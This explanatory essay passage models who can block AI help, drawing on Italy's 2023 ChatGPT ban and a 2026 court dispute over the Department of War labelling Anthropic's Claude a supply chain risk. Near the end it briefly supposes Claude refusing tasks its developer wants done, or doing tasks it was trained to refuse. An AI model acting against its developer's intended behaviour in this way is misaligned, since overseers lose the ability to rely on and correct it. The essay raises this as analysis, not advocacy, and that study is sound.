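Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 resembled a service outage. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the ban's effects using data from 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that experienced developers were no less productive overall, although simple tasks such as debugging took slightly longer. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) also reports that the study found no significant overall effect on Italian users' output.

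In the terms of the electricity game, someone chose "withhold" during the ban, and the work continued. This is evidence that ordinary programming was still human-forceable in Italy in 2023, at least for a short time. Some developers may not have used ChatGPT before the ban, and others may have got around it, which weakens this evidence.

The result may not apply to later years either. *AI and jobs* reports an estimate that, by the end of 2024, developers in the United States wrote about 30% of their functions, or small units of code, with the help of AI. A longer interruption at that level of use could have a different effect. The effect would also depend on whether the developers had to maintain code they had not written.

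### Who can block the AI's help?

The Italian government imposed the ban on ChatGPT. A US court case also concerns power over an AI, in this case a developer's power over its own.

Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the US Department of War demanded in February 2026 that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In March the Department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

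On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Department's decision. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Manipulation here meant stopping Claude from carrying out national security tasks that the Department considered authorised and necessary.

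Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic denied having a back door or a remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions indefinitely. What Anthropic can block therefore depends on the time frame. If there is no kill switch, it may be unable to block the installed version from working tonight, but it can still block an up-to-date version from doing the same task next year.

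The court also separated the power to block from the reasons for using it, accepting that Anthropic might have noble intentions but holding that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its restrictions. The judge warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

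A model of this dispute needs at least the Department and Anthropic as separate players, rather than only "humans" and "an AI". For example, either organisation can block the outcome "an up-to-date version of Claude does a task that Anthropic's terms prohibit". The Department can do so by not using Claude, and Anthropic can do so by training new versions to refuse. The outcome is both-needed, but both parties are human organisations. If they formed one coalition and training worked as intended, they could force the outcome.

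Claude becomes a third player if it might refuse a task that Anthropic wants it to do, or do one that Anthropic has trained it to refuse. The Department's response to a block should depend on whether the block comes from Anthropic or from Claude. The Department can deal with a developer through contracts, laws or a rival supplier. If the model itself is unreliable, a better contract will not help, and a rival's model might have the same fault.

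The court decided only that the Department had enough support for identifying a risk, not that Anthropic ever disabled Claude or would have done so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down a separate designation under a different law, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record in that case "slim". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the litigation as ongoing in November.

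The case also does not show that an outcome has left human control. That would require evidence that the Department could once do certain tasks without Claude and had lost the ability. The Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, which suggests that it expected to manage without Claude.
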